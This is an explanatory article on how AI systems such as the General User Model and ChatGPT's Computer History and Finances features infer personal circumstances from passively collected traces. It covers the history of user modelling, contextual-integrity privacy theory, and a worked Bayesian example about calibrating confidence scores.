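# Persistent user models learned from passive observation, and the risks of inferring personal circumstances

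## What is a persistent model of a user, and how does passive observation feed it?

A user model is a stored set of statements that a computer system holds about one person. For example, a music service might record that a subscriber prefers jazz, and a tutoring program might track which lessons a pupil has mastered. The model is persistent if the system keeps it after a session ends and uses it in later ones. For decades most user models covered one narrow topic. Since about 2025, researchers and companies have built much broader ones using large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One of these newer models can hold statements about a person's work, money, health and friends.

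Many persistent user models learn by passive observation: they collect traces of what a person does without asking any questions. A trace is the record an action leaves, such as a page visit in a browser's history, a card payment on a bank statement or a keystroke in a log. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented design, the General User Model (GUM), in terms that also suit the wider subject.

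### From a trace to a conclusion

Suppose a friend's wedding invitation appears on someone's screen. The system takes a screenshot and stores it with its source, the time and an identifier. Shaikh and colleagues call the stored item an observation and treat it as a factual record that the invitation was on this screen at this moment. A language model then reads the observation and writes propositions, which are sentences about the person. Each proposition gets a confidence score from 0 to 1. One might be that the user has an invitation to a friend's wedding, which scores 1.0 because the screenshot shows the invitation. Another might be that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, which scores 0.4 because nobody mentioned a suit.

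The suit is an inference, because the traces do not state it. The boundary between observation and inference is less sharp than the example suggests, since the invitation could belong to a flatmate who borrowed the laptop. Many observations can support one proposition, as when repeated searches for hiking trails in Colorado and visits to outdoor equipment sites all suggest an interest in hiking. A single screenshot may also support several propositions.

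A system can also draw conclusions from gaps in a user's recorded activity. In *ChatGPT 能监控电脑了，体验过后我决定让他多看两眼*, the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026) tested Computer History, a ChatGPT feature that logs clicks, keystrokes and switches between apps on a Mac. The reporter asked what they had been doing before their lunch break, without saying when the break began. ChatGPT found no activity between about 12:01 and a document edit at 12:48, and inferred that the gap was lunch. This was a reasonable guess, but a phone call with a doctor could have left the same 47-minute gap. The reporter also asked for the name of a shop from a post they had closed that morning. ChatGPT found it by going back through the browser history to the page, which required no inference about the reporter.

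### What a person said and what a system concluded

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) base *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* on this difference, which they describe as one between memory and inference. In their example, Alice asks a chatbot to help her write a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. The system can store that she asked for sick leave, because she said so. A language model can also use the request to make plausible guesses about her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and what is wrong with her, none of which she has mentioned.

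One paper describes the process in two steps. The system first extracts the facts stated in a message, then infers from them something the person never stated. In the paper's example, a user writes in a sick-leave note that she woke up with a fever again and that she can send a client handoff tonight. The system stores each statement as an observation with a link back to the message. It then infers with 78% confidence that she may feel work pressure while sick, and also infers that she may have an ongoing health problem.

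The extra content comes from background knowledge about workplaces and illness. Monteiro and colleagues say that the mutual information between the message and the attribute is low, so the message alone does little to reduce uncertainty, and knowledge of the general population supplies the rest. This wording is a little loose, because mutual information is itself a property of a population. Alice's email is informative if emails like hers do go together with certain roles or illnesses. Otherwise, the system is mostly repeating what is common in the population and would guess much the same about almost anyone, but the guess would still enter the profile as a statement about Alice.

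She can compare a stored note with her own words and will usually recognise it, but an inferred conclusion matches no sentence she wrote, and she may never learn that it exists. Being careful about what she types also protects her less against inference, because she would have to foresee what a well-read stranger could work out from it. Monteiro and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which users struggled to do this. People may also accept one kind of record and object to the other, a question Monteiro and colleagues examine in their study of 18 ChatGPT users.

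Commercial products use the word "memory" more loosely. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an older version, a list of separate saved items, and a newer one, a broad summary that ChatGPT keeps updating. Depending on the user's plan and region, memory can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. A saved item may stay close to what the user typed, but a summary that draws on their inbox leaves far more room for conclusions they never typed.

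### Forms, scores and segments

The simplest of the older kinds of user profile is a form. Unlike a passively learned model, a form lets the person choose what to write, know what it contains and leave a box empty. In *Users are individuals* (1983), the computer scientist Elaine Rich compared forms with letting the system infer facts about the user. She favoured inference because people are unreliable sources of information about themselves and do not want to answer a long list of questions before they can start. She acknowledged that most of the resulting model consists of guesses.

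A recommender, the software that suggests the next song or series, learns from behaviour, but it typically stores only a score for how well an item is likely to suit a person. Shaikh and colleagues argue that such models are too narrow to be useful elsewhere, because a prediction about tomorrow's television doesn't help a calendar or mail program. Their design adds breadth, which also causes most of the privacy problems.

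Advertising segments come closer. A segment is a label, such as "new parent", that a platform attaches to many people so that advertisers can target them. The platform often infers it from browsing. Monteiro and colleagues review more than a decade of research on such profiles, including studies of the pages on which Google and Facebook show people their advertising interests. The inferences often surprised users, who found some useful and others creepy, so the unease is older than chatbots. But a segment normally comes from a predefined list and describes a group, whereas a GUM can write propositions about one person that are on no advertiser's list. One such proposition was that an author of the GUM paper was struggling with the paper's technical evaluation (confidence 0.5).

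### From Grundy to the Office Assistant

The idea of a program that infers things about its user and tracks how certain they are goes back to Rich's work in the late 1970s. Her program Grundy recommended novels. It asked each new user for a few words of self-description, which triggered what Rich called stereotypes, meaning bundles of traits that often occur together. The "sports person" stereotype, for example, included a taste for thrills and little interest in romance. Each trigger had a rating for how likely the stereotype was to fit, and each trait had a rating for how likely it was if the stereotype did fit. Grundy also recorded the reasons for every value so that it could resolve conflicts later, and it saved each user's model for their next visit.

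In one sample model, Grundy infers from a user's name that she is a woman, and the stereotype for women then supplies a low tolerance for violence in books, with a certainty rating of 597, where facts treated as certain, such as her sex, get 1000. Rich wrote the stereotypes from her own intuition, but they worked fairly well: users called 72% of Grundy's suggestions good, against 47% of random suggestions. That is decent evidence that crude guesses help in choosing a novel, where a mistake does almost no harm. Grundy also partly corrected its stereotypes. It initially assumed that male readers preferred fast plots, but the men who used it were university staff and graduate students, and it gradually shifted the stereotype towards their more philosophical tastes.

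Others then tried to build general-purpose user modeling systems that any program could use. Tim Finin's chapter *GUMS*, which Kobsa (1993), in *User Modeling*, dates to 1989, presents a General User Modeling Shell. An earlier paper by Finin and Drager, *GUMS 1*, explains the logic. The program gave each statement about a user one of four values: true, assumed true, assumed false or false. If it classed someone as a programmer, it treated it as certain that she knew what a file was and assumed that she knew what a file directory was. It dropped the assumption if it was told that she had never heard of directories, but if she had never heard of files, it dropped the whole stereotype and looked for another. GUMS relied on an application to supply these facts and did not observe users itself.

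Kobsa's survey also describes a proposal much closer to present-day systems. In 1991 Jon Orwant envisaged a "personalization server" that would constantly gather information from people's everyday activities at work and answer queries about them from any program. Kobsa doubted that such a shared server could draw more than fairly shallow conclusions unless it had the specialist knowledge of every application it served. He also worried about misuse, and advised particular caution with long-term characteristics because their abuse is probably more serious and people regard them as more personal.

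Passive observation in the full sense began with Lumière, a project that Microsoft Research started in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for the spreadsheet program Excel that tried to infer what help a user needed from the user's actions. It used a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The hidden variables were the user's goals and needs, and the observed ones were signs such as a sudden pause or a search through several menus. Each new sign changed the probabilities of about 40 possible problems, and older signs counted for less. Excel produced no usable record of what people did in it, so the team needed a special version from its developers, and then had to write definitions that turned raw mouse movements into events such as "menu surfing".

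Before building the network, the researchers had human experts watch spreadsheet users on a monitor in another room and type advice to them. The experts could often identify a user's goal but were usually unsure. When they guessed wrong, users still took the advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned, which the experts mistook for confirmation. A program that acts on its own inferences and then observes the user's response could make the same mistake.

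The prototype kept a lasting profile of each user's competence. Microsoft derived the Office Assistant, an animated helper, from the research and shipped it in January 1997, but this version kept no such profile. It used only the most recent events and discarded the rest.

### What large language models changed

Eric Horvitz led the Lumière paper and co-wrote the GUM paper. Both designs infer hidden facts about a user from behaviour and attach a degree of belief to them, but they differ in the inputs they can take and the outputs they can produce.

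Lumière could use only the events that its designers had defined and wired up. A GUM accepts anything that its underlying model can read, including screenshots, notifications, files and email. Because it can read screenshots, nobody has to instrument a program first. Monteiro and colleagues needed only modest changes to run the same method on people's exported ChatGPT conversations.

The output is just as open, because a GUM writes ordinary sentences and its designers set no limit on their subject. Grundy, by contrast, could fill in only the traits for which Rich had made a slot, and none of its slots concerned debt or pregnancy. This openness makes a GUM useful for many tasks. It also means that a GUM can start keeping track of pregnancies without anyone deciding that it should, and that nobody can list everything it might conclude by looking at its design.

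Kobsa's objection to a shared server is much weaker here, because a language model already has general knowledge of medicine, banking and office life. Rich's stereotypes probably persist, though, because training on vast amounts of text teaches a model which traits tend to go together. These associations are now inside the model, and a designer cannot look up the rating on a single link as Rich could.

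### Products on the market

ChatGPT is the main mass-market case. *ChatGPT Gets Better at Remembering Info About You With Memory Improvements* (MacRumors, 2025) reported an upgrade to its memory of past conversations on 10 April 2025. On 20 April 2026, OpenAI released Chronicle (Neowin, *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex*, 2026), which built memories for the coding assistant Codex from recent screen content. OpenAI's *Chronicle* page describes it as an opt-in preview for Pro subscribers on Macs. Computer History replaced it on 13 August 2026. According to *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (Constantin, 2026), Computer History logs clicks, keystrokes, shortcuts and app switches instead of taking pictures of the screen. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list it as off by default and available to Pro, Business and Enterprise users, with Pro users in the European Economic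 Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom getting it on 20 August. *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* (Windows Central) likened it to Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows.

OpenAI released ChatGPT's finance and health features separately. The personal finance feature, now called Finances, connects to a user's bank accounts. In the United States, it became available to Plus subscribers on 26 June 2026 and to Free and Go users on 2 October. Health, which reads medical records and Apple Health data, began rolling out in the United States on 23 July. Anthropic's chatbot Claude has a comparable finance product, Personal Finance. *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) found in November that the two products differ in their privacy settings.

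These products fit the idea of passive observation to different degrees. Computer History is the clearest example. With Finances, the user deliberately links an account once, and after that an ordinary card payment can serve as a trace. Chat memory relies largely on what people type to the chatbot, although connected apps add other sources. Judging by OpenAI's documentation, none of them appears to be a GUM in the strict sense, since its page on memory mentions no confidence scores.

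### Contextual integrity

Whether such a profile invades someone's privacy depends on how the information is shared as well as how secret it is. Researchers in this area rely most on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. It holds that people share information in settings that have their own norms, and that sharing respects privacy as long as it follows those norms. Monteiro and colleagues summarise the relevant factors as the type of information, the social context, the recipient and the principle under which the information is shared.

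Suppose a man tells his pharmacist which antidepressant he takes, and the pharmacist calls his doctor to check that it is safe with a new prescription. Few people would object. If the pharmacist told the man's employer about the drug, most would call it a serious breach. In both cases the pharmacist shares the same fact with someone outside the original conversation, so simply dividing facts into public and private cannot explain the difference.

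Suppose the man links his bank account to a chatbot to get help with a budget. The chatbot receives his monthly pharmacy payment along with his rent and groceries, as he asked. If it then concludes that he has a long-term illness, it holds health information that nobody gave it, in a setting whose norms concern money.

Shaikh and colleagues built a filter based on this theory into the GUM. It tries to estimate what a user would not expect the system to record and to leave that out. Monteiro and colleagues use the theory to score how sensitive each inference is. They also argue that checking where information goes is not enough when a system produces new information. In their view, norms govern whether the system should draw a conclusion, whether it should keep it, and whom it may tell.

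## How does a system turn browsing, banking and screen activity into propositions about a person?

The GUM uses a vision model to describe the screen in words and a text-only model to turn that description into propositions about the user. The text-only model never receives the screenshot, so it cannot detect when the vision model has misread something. ChatGPT's features collect other kinds of data and seem to leave more of the interpretation until the user asks a question.

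### Observers

Shaikh and colleagues use the word "observer" for a program that collects traces and sends them to the GUM. An audio observer, for example, would transcribe speech from the microphone and send the GUM the text. They built two observers for the Mac. The notification observer forwards the text of each alert from the operating system's notification database. The screen observer takes a screenshot after keyboard or mouse activity, so someone who reads a long letter on screen without touching anything leaves little evidence of having read it.

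The vision model, Qwen 2.5 VL, first transcribes what was on the screen in the screenshots, including open programs, window titles and tabs. It then describes what the user did across up to ten different screenshots. In a sample from the first author's computer, the transcript lists the files open in Xcode, Apple's programming tool. According to the description, the author was drawing a mock-up in the design program Figma, editing the GUM paper and debugging an app.

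Some of this is already interpretation. In one sentence, the model guesses that a warning in the paper's editor was "possibly due to a formatting issue". Shaikh and colleagues describe observations as a factual record, which fits a screenshot better than a model's description of ten screenshots. They report that the GUM occasionally invented applications that were not on the user's computer, and such mistakes could easily start at this stage.

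The sample also shows how words on a screen can mislead. The mock-up contained cards labelled "Suit Rentals in Chicago" and "Flights to Chicago" because the author was drawing an interface like the GUM's own. The vision model recorded that the cards were in a design program. A shorter description might have left that out, and the cards would then have looked like evidence that the author was looking for a suit or planning a trip.

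A person's actions on a page can be as informative as its text. During a five-day trial of Gumbo, an assistant that runs on a GUM, one participant watched video game streams. Gumbo used where and how long the participant paused a stream, and which parts they replayed, to infer which game characters interested them. It then suggested other streamers who played the same characters, and the participant later watched some of them.

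A GUM also accepts data from outside the computer's screen. The first author exported workout logs and step counts from a phone, saved them as text files and fed them in unprocessed. The GUM inferred, with a confidence of 0.6, that the author was putting the paper deadline ahead of routine exercise. Step counts contain nothing about deadlines, so the model had to combine them with existing information about the paper. An injury or a heavy cold would also have lowered the counts.

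Email is hard to draw inferences from because other people write most of what arrives in an inbox. In one evaluation, 18 participants each gave a GUM their last 200 emails. From messages about airline bonuses and credit card rewards, one GUM inferred that its user was probably a frequent traveller. The participant marked this as correct, but many people who seldom fly get the same emails.

### Reasoning before the proposition

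An observation that gets past the GUM's privacy filter goes to the text-only model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model first writes an explanation of how the observation relates to the user, and only then writes the proposition. Shaikh and colleagues express the second step as

proposition ~ P_LM( · | reasoning, observation)

The language model (LM) writes its explanation before the proposition, so both the explanation and the observation can influence the conclusion. Shaikh and colleagues say this order gives users some account of why the system drew an inference, and that language models generally perform better when they write out their reasoning first.

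In one example, the screenshots show the user switching between YouTube and Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. The model's explanation is that the user appears distracted by an ice cream recipe video and is typing only now and then. The proposition is milder, saying only that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing. The first author, whose screen it was, confirms this proposition. The word "distracted" stays in the stored explanation, and after a second incident the system revised the proposition to include "regularly distracted".

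The wording of a proposition also depends on the model's instructions. Shaikh and colleagues told the model to make accurate and truthful assessments of the user, and they suspect that this made some propositions too candid. One participant occasionally ordered food delivery, and the GUM concluded from their emails that they valued convenience and were willing to pay for it. A model with different instructions might have recorded only the food orders.

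With each proposition, the GUM stores a confidence score, a decay score for how quickly the proposition goes out of date, the written reasoning and links to the evidence, which Shaikh and colleagues call grounding. One proposition is that the author is debugging a memory leak (a fault that makes a program use more and more memory). Its reasoning mentions a profiling tool on the screen, graphs of rising memory use and debugging statements the author was adding. A reader could check each of these against the observations.

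The five people in the Gumbo trial could readily trace propositions about their employer or research field to particular websites, files or messages. They found it harder to work out where propositions about their values, skills or feelings came from, such as a claim that one participant was unhappy with their job. Some found this lack of transparency annoying. An evidence link can lead to twenty screenshots, none of which shows unhappiness, and the user has to decide whether the model's explanation is convincing.

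### The wedding suit

Shaikh and colleagues extend the wedding invitation example with Gumbo. The system holds a proposition that the author is probably going to a friend's wedding in Chicago, with a confidence of 0.8. Gumbo searches the GUM for related propositions and finds one that the author owns no suitable formal wear (0.6), based on visits to clothing sites, and another that the author needs to budget as a PhD student (0.5), supported by recent checks of a bank account.

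A language model reads all of this and the underlying observations, then suggests a search for cheap suit rentals in Chicago. Gumbo runs the search but doesn't order a suit, because an order would be hard to undo. In the author's case, it found a place to rent one within budget.

The suggestion fits best if the author is going to Chicago, has no suit and needs to save money. If these three propositions were independent, the chance that all are true would be 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.24. Gumbo has the model separately estimate how likely the user is to find any value in the suggestion, rather than multiplying these probabilities. That estimate may reasonably be higher, since someone with plenty of money may still appreciate a cheap rental.

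The proposition about formal wear is the weakest of the three. People who own several suits also visit clothing sites, perhaps more often than people who own none, and no observer has access to the author's wardrobe. A mistake here would give the user one useless suggestion, but the same process can run on traces where a mistake would matter much more.

### A missing salary

Consider a fictional case. Ana's employer paid her salary into the same bank account on 28 January and 28 February. On 28 March nothing arrives. That evening she reads a web page about redundancy rights, which protect employees whose jobs the employer is cutting, and then visits two job sites. A system with access to her bank account and her browser could store these observations:

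- Bank account, 28 January and 28 February: a payment from her employer.
- Bank account, 28 March: the day's transactions, none of them from her employer.
- Browser, evening of 28 March: a page about redundancy rights, open for six minutes.
- Browser, a little later: visits to two job sites.

None of these items records a missing salary, because a payment that never happens produces no transaction. The system has to infer it by comparing the transactions on 28 March with the payment it expected based on the two earlier months. This inference is safe if the bank's data are up to date. Even "Ana read about redundancy rights" goes slightly further than the record, which shows only that the page was open. The GUM's scoring instructions allow for this by reminding the model that a user may only have glanced at something on the screen.

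The system might write three propositions about Ana, each a larger inference than the one before. The first, that no salary has reached her linked account this month, adds almost nothing to the observations. The second is that she has lost her job, and the third is that she is short of money.

The third proposition does not follow from the second. Ana could lose her job and still have savings, a partner's income or a large redundancy payment, and she could be broke while employed. The third proposition may be easier to support than the claim about her job, because a system that reads her bank account can check the balance. But a low balance is weak evidence if she keeps her savings at another bank.

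At least four other explanations deserve a place next to job loss.

| Explanation | Missing salary | Page on redundancy rights | Two job sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has lost her job | Fits, if her notice period is over | Fits | Fits |
| Her salary now goes to a new bank | Fits | Unexplained | Unexplained |
| The payroll is late | Fits | Fits, if the delay worries her | Fits, if the delay worries her |
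| She is on unpaid parental leave | Fits | Fits, if she fears for her job | Possible |
| She is doing research for a friend | Unexplained | Fits | Fits |

Late payroll explains Ana's activity that evening about as well as job loss does. An employee whose pay hasn't come through may look up her rights that night and see who else is hiring. Job loss explains the missing salary less well than it seems to. An employer who cuts a job usually gives notice and keeps paying until the notice runs out, so most people read about their rights weeks before the money stops. If her pay is just late, Ana still has a job, and the accurate proposition would be that she is worried about it.

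Two ordinary explanations can also both be true. Ana may have moved her salary to a new bank in March and then had a call from a friend who had just lost a job. A single cause is generally more likely than a coincidence, but how much more likely depends on how common each event is, and people switch banks and help their friends fairly often.

The GUM could store several of these explanations at once. But in the procedure that Shaikh and colleagues describe, the model writes an explanation and then a proposition that builds on it, without having to list the alternatives first. A language model can write a fluent explanation for any row of the table, so a convincing one is weak evidence that the model picked the right row. A designer could ask for two or three rival explanations before any proposition, though this would take more computing.

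What a system can infer also depends on where its traces come from. A GUM with only the screen observer would have Ana's browsing from that evening, but it could notice the missing salary only if she opened her bank's website, and the privacy filter might well block that observation. In ChatGPT, the Computer History feature would collect the browsing, and the separate Finances feature would collect the bank data showing the missing salary.

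### Computer History

Computer History could record Ana's browsing. It logs events through the macOS accessibility framework, which exists mainly to let tools such as screen readers work with other programs. The events stay on the Mac in temporary files for up to 48 hours. According to IT Brief Australia, a short-lived Codex session processes them on the company's servers and produces a memory file, which the Mac stores as plain text.

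MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* prints part of one summary file from August 2026. The system wrote a new file about every ten minutes, which adds up to dozens in a working day. Each file has a title, a short description and a list of the apps in use, followed by a summary paragraph, a section headed "Important non-obvious context about the user" and a longer account of the ten minutes. The full file is just under 700 words.

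The reviewer was drafting the article at the time. According to the summary, the user kept writing in the note-taking app Obsidian, consulted OpenAI's documentation in Safari, exchanged a few messages with a colleague and queued a screenshot for upload. The summary's wording that "no completed upload" was observed by the end of the period is careful, because the upload may have finished a minute later.

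Despite its heading, the "non-obvious context" mostly lists the names of a folder, a draft, an image uploader and the colleague. Only one entry is plainly a guess, that the ChatGPT settings page, which was open for a time, was "likely related" to the article. The word "likely" expresses uncertainty as a confidence score does in a GUM, but the printed text contains no number. None of the entries concerns the reviewer's mood, health or finances.

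A single file from a technology journalist's working day is weak evidence of what the system would write about Ana's evening. The system might note only that the user opened a page on redundancy rights and then two job sites. That description would be accurate, but anyone who read it, or any model that received it later, could still infer that she had lost her job or feared losing it.

Computer History takes no screenshots, but some on-screen content still gets into its files. The printed example includes a note that the upload page showed one queued item and an upload button, so the events evidently carry some text from the page. But the post that 爱范儿's reporter recovered was not stored in Computer History itself, so it is hard to predict how much of the redundancy article would end up in Ana's file.

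Chronicle, the earlier version, worked more like the GUM's screen observer. According to OpenAI's documentation, a temporary Codex session could process selected screenshots, text extracted from them, timing information and file paths, then summarise recent activity. If Ana had opened her bank statement, Chronicle could have captured the balance. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI describes Computer History as a rebuilt system rather than a renamed Chronicle.

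爱范儿's lunch-break test also suggests that the system draws its conclusions while answering a question, since it interpreted the gap in the log only then. It went on to compare the reporter's draft with an outline in another document, identify the missing parts and suggest where to resume. The searches took five or six minutes. A GUM would have done much of this interpretation in advance and stored the result as propositions, which the user could have read before anyone asked a question.

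Gaps in the log are also ambiguous. Computer History leaves out private browsing and any apps the user has excluded, so half an hour in an excluded app looks much the same as half an hour away from the desk. The MacStories reviewer, for example, excluded three password managers before starting. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* cautions that the feature can use only the activity it captured.

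OpenAI's launch text for Computer History, quoted by Windows Central, says users can "understand patterns in how you work" and turn repeated tasks into skills, which are saved instructions that ChatGPT can reuse. After the reporter's search, a suggestion appeared to save the method as a skill called "Activity recall". So the system generalises from behaviour, at least about work routines. OpenAI's guide explains how to turn the feature on and what to ask it, but not how the system derives patterns from events, and it mentions no confidence scores.

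Deleting event files after 48 hours helps protect privacy, but it also removes the evidence behind older memories. If a memory file from last week wrongly says that Ana opened a page, she can check it against her browser history or her own recollection, but not against the clicks and keystrokes it was based on. The GUM stores each proposition with its supporting observations, which makes checking easier but leaves much more sensitive material in storage.

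### Finances and financial memories

Bank data arrive as dates, amounts and payees, so a system can process them without a vision model. When ChatGPT's finance feature launched as a preview in May 2026, Quartz reported that it connected to more than 12,000 institutions through Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts. ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot move money or read full account numbers.

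According to OpenAI, once the user logs in, ChatGPT syncs the data and sorts them into categories. The user then gets a dashboard of investments, spending, subscriptions and upcoming payments. This involves some small inferences. A bank record does not show whether a pharmacy payment was for medicine or shampoo, and an upcoming payment is a forecast. Users can easily correct mistakes in these inferences, since they know what they bought and which bills they pay.

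On 21 September 2026 OpenAI began letting Plus and Pro users in the United States connect their credit report from the credit bureau Experian and their VantageScore 3.0, which estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan. This connection is separate from the one through Plaid. The data update monthly, and alerts can cover a new account, a new address or a new inquiry, which usually means a lender has checked the report. A credit score is itself an inference about a person, so ChatGPT receives a conclusion that another company has drawn.

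"Financial memories" are the part of ChatGPT's finance features that most resembles a stored profile. In OpenAI's examples, the user tells ChatGPT about saving for a car early next year or still owing money to their parents, and ChatGPT can save this for future conversations. Digital Watch's *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT* describes them as a dedicated type of memory for financial conversations, which users can view on the Finances page. A bank statement might show a monthly transfer to someone with the same surname, while the memory records what the user said about it, that the transfer repays a loan.

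These examples all start from something the user typed. They don't show whether ChatGPT could also save a conclusion of its own, such as that Ana has lost her income, or whether it would attach a confidence level. OpenAI says the benefit is helping to "connect the dots" across a user's accounts, goals and earlier statements, which covers almost any kind of inference.

According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps a tax estimate after the user deletes the uploaded tax document it came from. The user can then no longer check the estimate against the document unless they kept a copy.

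Finances could detect that Ana's salary is missing, but it would not have her browsing history. OpenAI suggests that users ask whether anything has changed in their spending, and a similar question from Ana about her income would reveal the missing payment on 28 March. A good answer would be that no payment from her employer has arrived yet, followed by a question about whether she expected one. Claude's Personal Finance has the same limitation, because a bank record contains an amount, a date and a payee but not the reason a payment stopped.

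An answer that states a guess as fact could affect later conversations. Suppose Ana asks whether she can still afford her rent, and ChatGPT begins its reply with "since you have lost your job". She may care only about the rent and not correct it. ChatGPT's general memory can draw on past chats, so the guess could later become part of her profile, with no bank record or web page attached.

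## What does a confidence score mean?

If a GUM stored the guess that Ana has lost her job, it would attach a confidence score. The score comes from asking a language model how much evidence there is for the guess, so although it looks like a probability, it doesn't measure how likely the guess is to be true.

### How the GUM gets its number

The model scores each proposition after writing the proposition and its explanation. Shaikh and colleagues ask it for a "support score" from 1 to 10 for how much evidence supports the proposition. They tell it to be conservative and to save scores of 8 to 10 for explicit, direct evidence that the user is engaging with what is on the screen. The software then rescales the score to run from 0 to 1, so a 6 apparently becomes 0.6. GUM's *Models API Reference*, the software package's documentation, lists confidence as an optional whole number, so a proposition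 can also have no score.

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, so a designer could also get a confidence score from the probabilities of the words it chose. Shaikh and colleagues decided against this because these probabilities tend to be too high. They rely on a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that asking a model for its confidence gave more trustworthy numbers. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that Tian's models rated their own answers, whereas a GUM rates claims about a person, and they assume that the result carries over.

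Word probabilities have an extra problem in a GUM, because the model writes the explanation before the proposition. Once the explanation describes the user as distracted, "distracted" becomes a likely word in the proposition whether or not it is true. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) reports the same problem with multiple-choice questions, where a model that had named its answer while reasoning then gave that answer's letter an inflated probability. With that caveat, stated confidence was often slightly better than word probabilities in the paper's tests on GPT-4o and two Llama models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites contrary evidence that a measure based on word probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does. Asking for a number was a reasonable choice, but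 the evidence for it is mixed.

A confidence score also depends on whether the question is how well the evidence supports a claim or how likely the claim is to be true. "The user has never been to the Moon" is almost certainly true, though nothing in anyone's browsing history supports it. Several traces suggest that Ana has lost her job, but the probability that she has also depends on how common job loss is and how often something else leaves the same traces. Rating the support for the claim doesn't require considering either.

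The scale is also coarse. If the software divides by ten, the lowest score a model can give is 0.1, which is far too high for a rare illness that a few web searches might suggest.

### Calibration

A score is useful as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that confidence matches truth over many claims. Suppose a system holds 100 propositions at 0.7. If it is well calibrated, about 70 of them are true. If only 50 are true it is overconfident, and if 90 are true it is underconfident. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the formal condition as

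Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C

where C is the confidence and Z is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is not. Nobody can check this on a single claim. If a system puts 0.7 on Ana's job loss and she turns out to be employed, it may still be perfectly calibrated, since it should be wrong about three in ten such claims.

A good confidence score also has to be higher for true claims than for false ones, which researchers call discrimination. A system can be perfectly calibrated without this if it gives every claim the same score, equal to its average accuracy. For example, if 1% of employees lose their job in a given month, a program that gives everyone a 1% chance every month is perfectly calibrated, but Ana's score would be the same whether or not she was about to lose her job.

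### Ana's missing salary by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. It requires the base rate, which is how often such a claim is true before considering the evidence. It also requires how often the evidence turns up when the claim is true and when it is false.

The numbers for Ana here are illustrative. Suppose that 1% of employees like her lose their job in any month, and that the salary goes missing in 95% of those cases. Suppose it also goes missing in 3% of other months, because payroll runs late or people change banks. "Lose their job" has to mean that the pay has stopped, since someone working out a notice period still gets a salary. Then

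P(job loss | no salary) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.03) ≈ 0.24

The calculation is easier to follow with counts of people. Out of 10,000 employees, 100 lose their job, and 95 of those get no salary. Of the 9,900 who keep their job, 297 also get no salary. That makes 392 people with a missing salary, of whom 95, or 24%, have lost their job. The missing payment raises the probability that Ana has lost her job from 1% to 24%, but she probably still has it.

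Suppose that 80% of people who have just lost a job visit job sites, compared with 10% of everyone else. Of the 95 people who lost their job and their salary, 76 visit job sites. If 10% of the other 297 do too, that adds about 30 people. Taking these visits into account raises the probability of job loss to 76 out of 106, or 72%.

This last step works only if the two signs are independent, meaning that among people who have not lost their job, those with a missing salary are just as likely to visit job sites as those without one. That is false, because a voluntary job change can produce both signs. A person who resigns to take a better job may go a month without pay between employers, and has probably spent time on job sites. Suppose a third of the 297 are changing jobs and visit job sites as often as people who lost theirs. That adds 79 visitors, and the remaining 198 add about 20. The probability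 of job loss is then 76 out of 175, or 43%.

| Group (out of 10,000 employees) | Lost their job | Did not | Chance of job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| No salary this month | 95 | 297 | 24% |
| No salary and job-site visits, treating the signs as independent | 76 | 30 | 72% |
| No salary and job-site visits, allowing for voluntary job changes | 76 | 99 | 43% |

Passive observation makes this mistake easy, because a single worry can leave dozens of traces. Ana also read a page about redundancy rights that evening. If a system treated that visit as independent evidence, ten times as likely if she had lost her job, its confidence that she had lost it would rise from 72% to 96%. But she may have opened the page and the job sites for the same reason, perhaps because her salary was late and she was worried. In that case, the extra page should raise the system's confidence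 much less.

A Bayesian network can handle shared causes if its designers include them. In the Lumière prototype, Horvitz and colleagues treated a pause in activity as a possible effect of needing help or being distracted, and they considered letting a difficult task make both more likely. A network for Ana could include a variable for voluntary job changes in the same way, but the designers would still have to find the probabilities. If the base rate were 3% instead of 1%, say because Ana's employer had announced cuts, the missing salary alone would give a probability of about 50%. For a proposition such as "the user is unhappy with their job", nobody has figures for how often unhappy people leave each kind of trace, although asking a model for a score will produce a number for any sentence.

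### Can the model's number be trusted?

Shaikh and colleagues base their idea of confidence on Bayesian accounts of conversation, in which people hold probabilistic beliefs about what they have in common. They suggest that the way a language model learns from its prompt can be "loosely interpreted as Bayesian updates".

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, tested something close to this with simulated users whose preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price were known to the researchers but hidden from the model. Each user chose one of three flights in each of five rounds, and the researchers could calculate exactly which flight Bayes' rule would recommend next. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, matched that recommendation about as often as chance, one time in three. It matched 84%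 of the time after training on the recommendations of a Bayesian program, and 69% after training on the users' real choices. So a language model can learn to approximate Bayes' rule, but this small one didn't do it without training. The GUM's Llama 3.3 is much larger, and Shaikh and colleagues did not train it for this.

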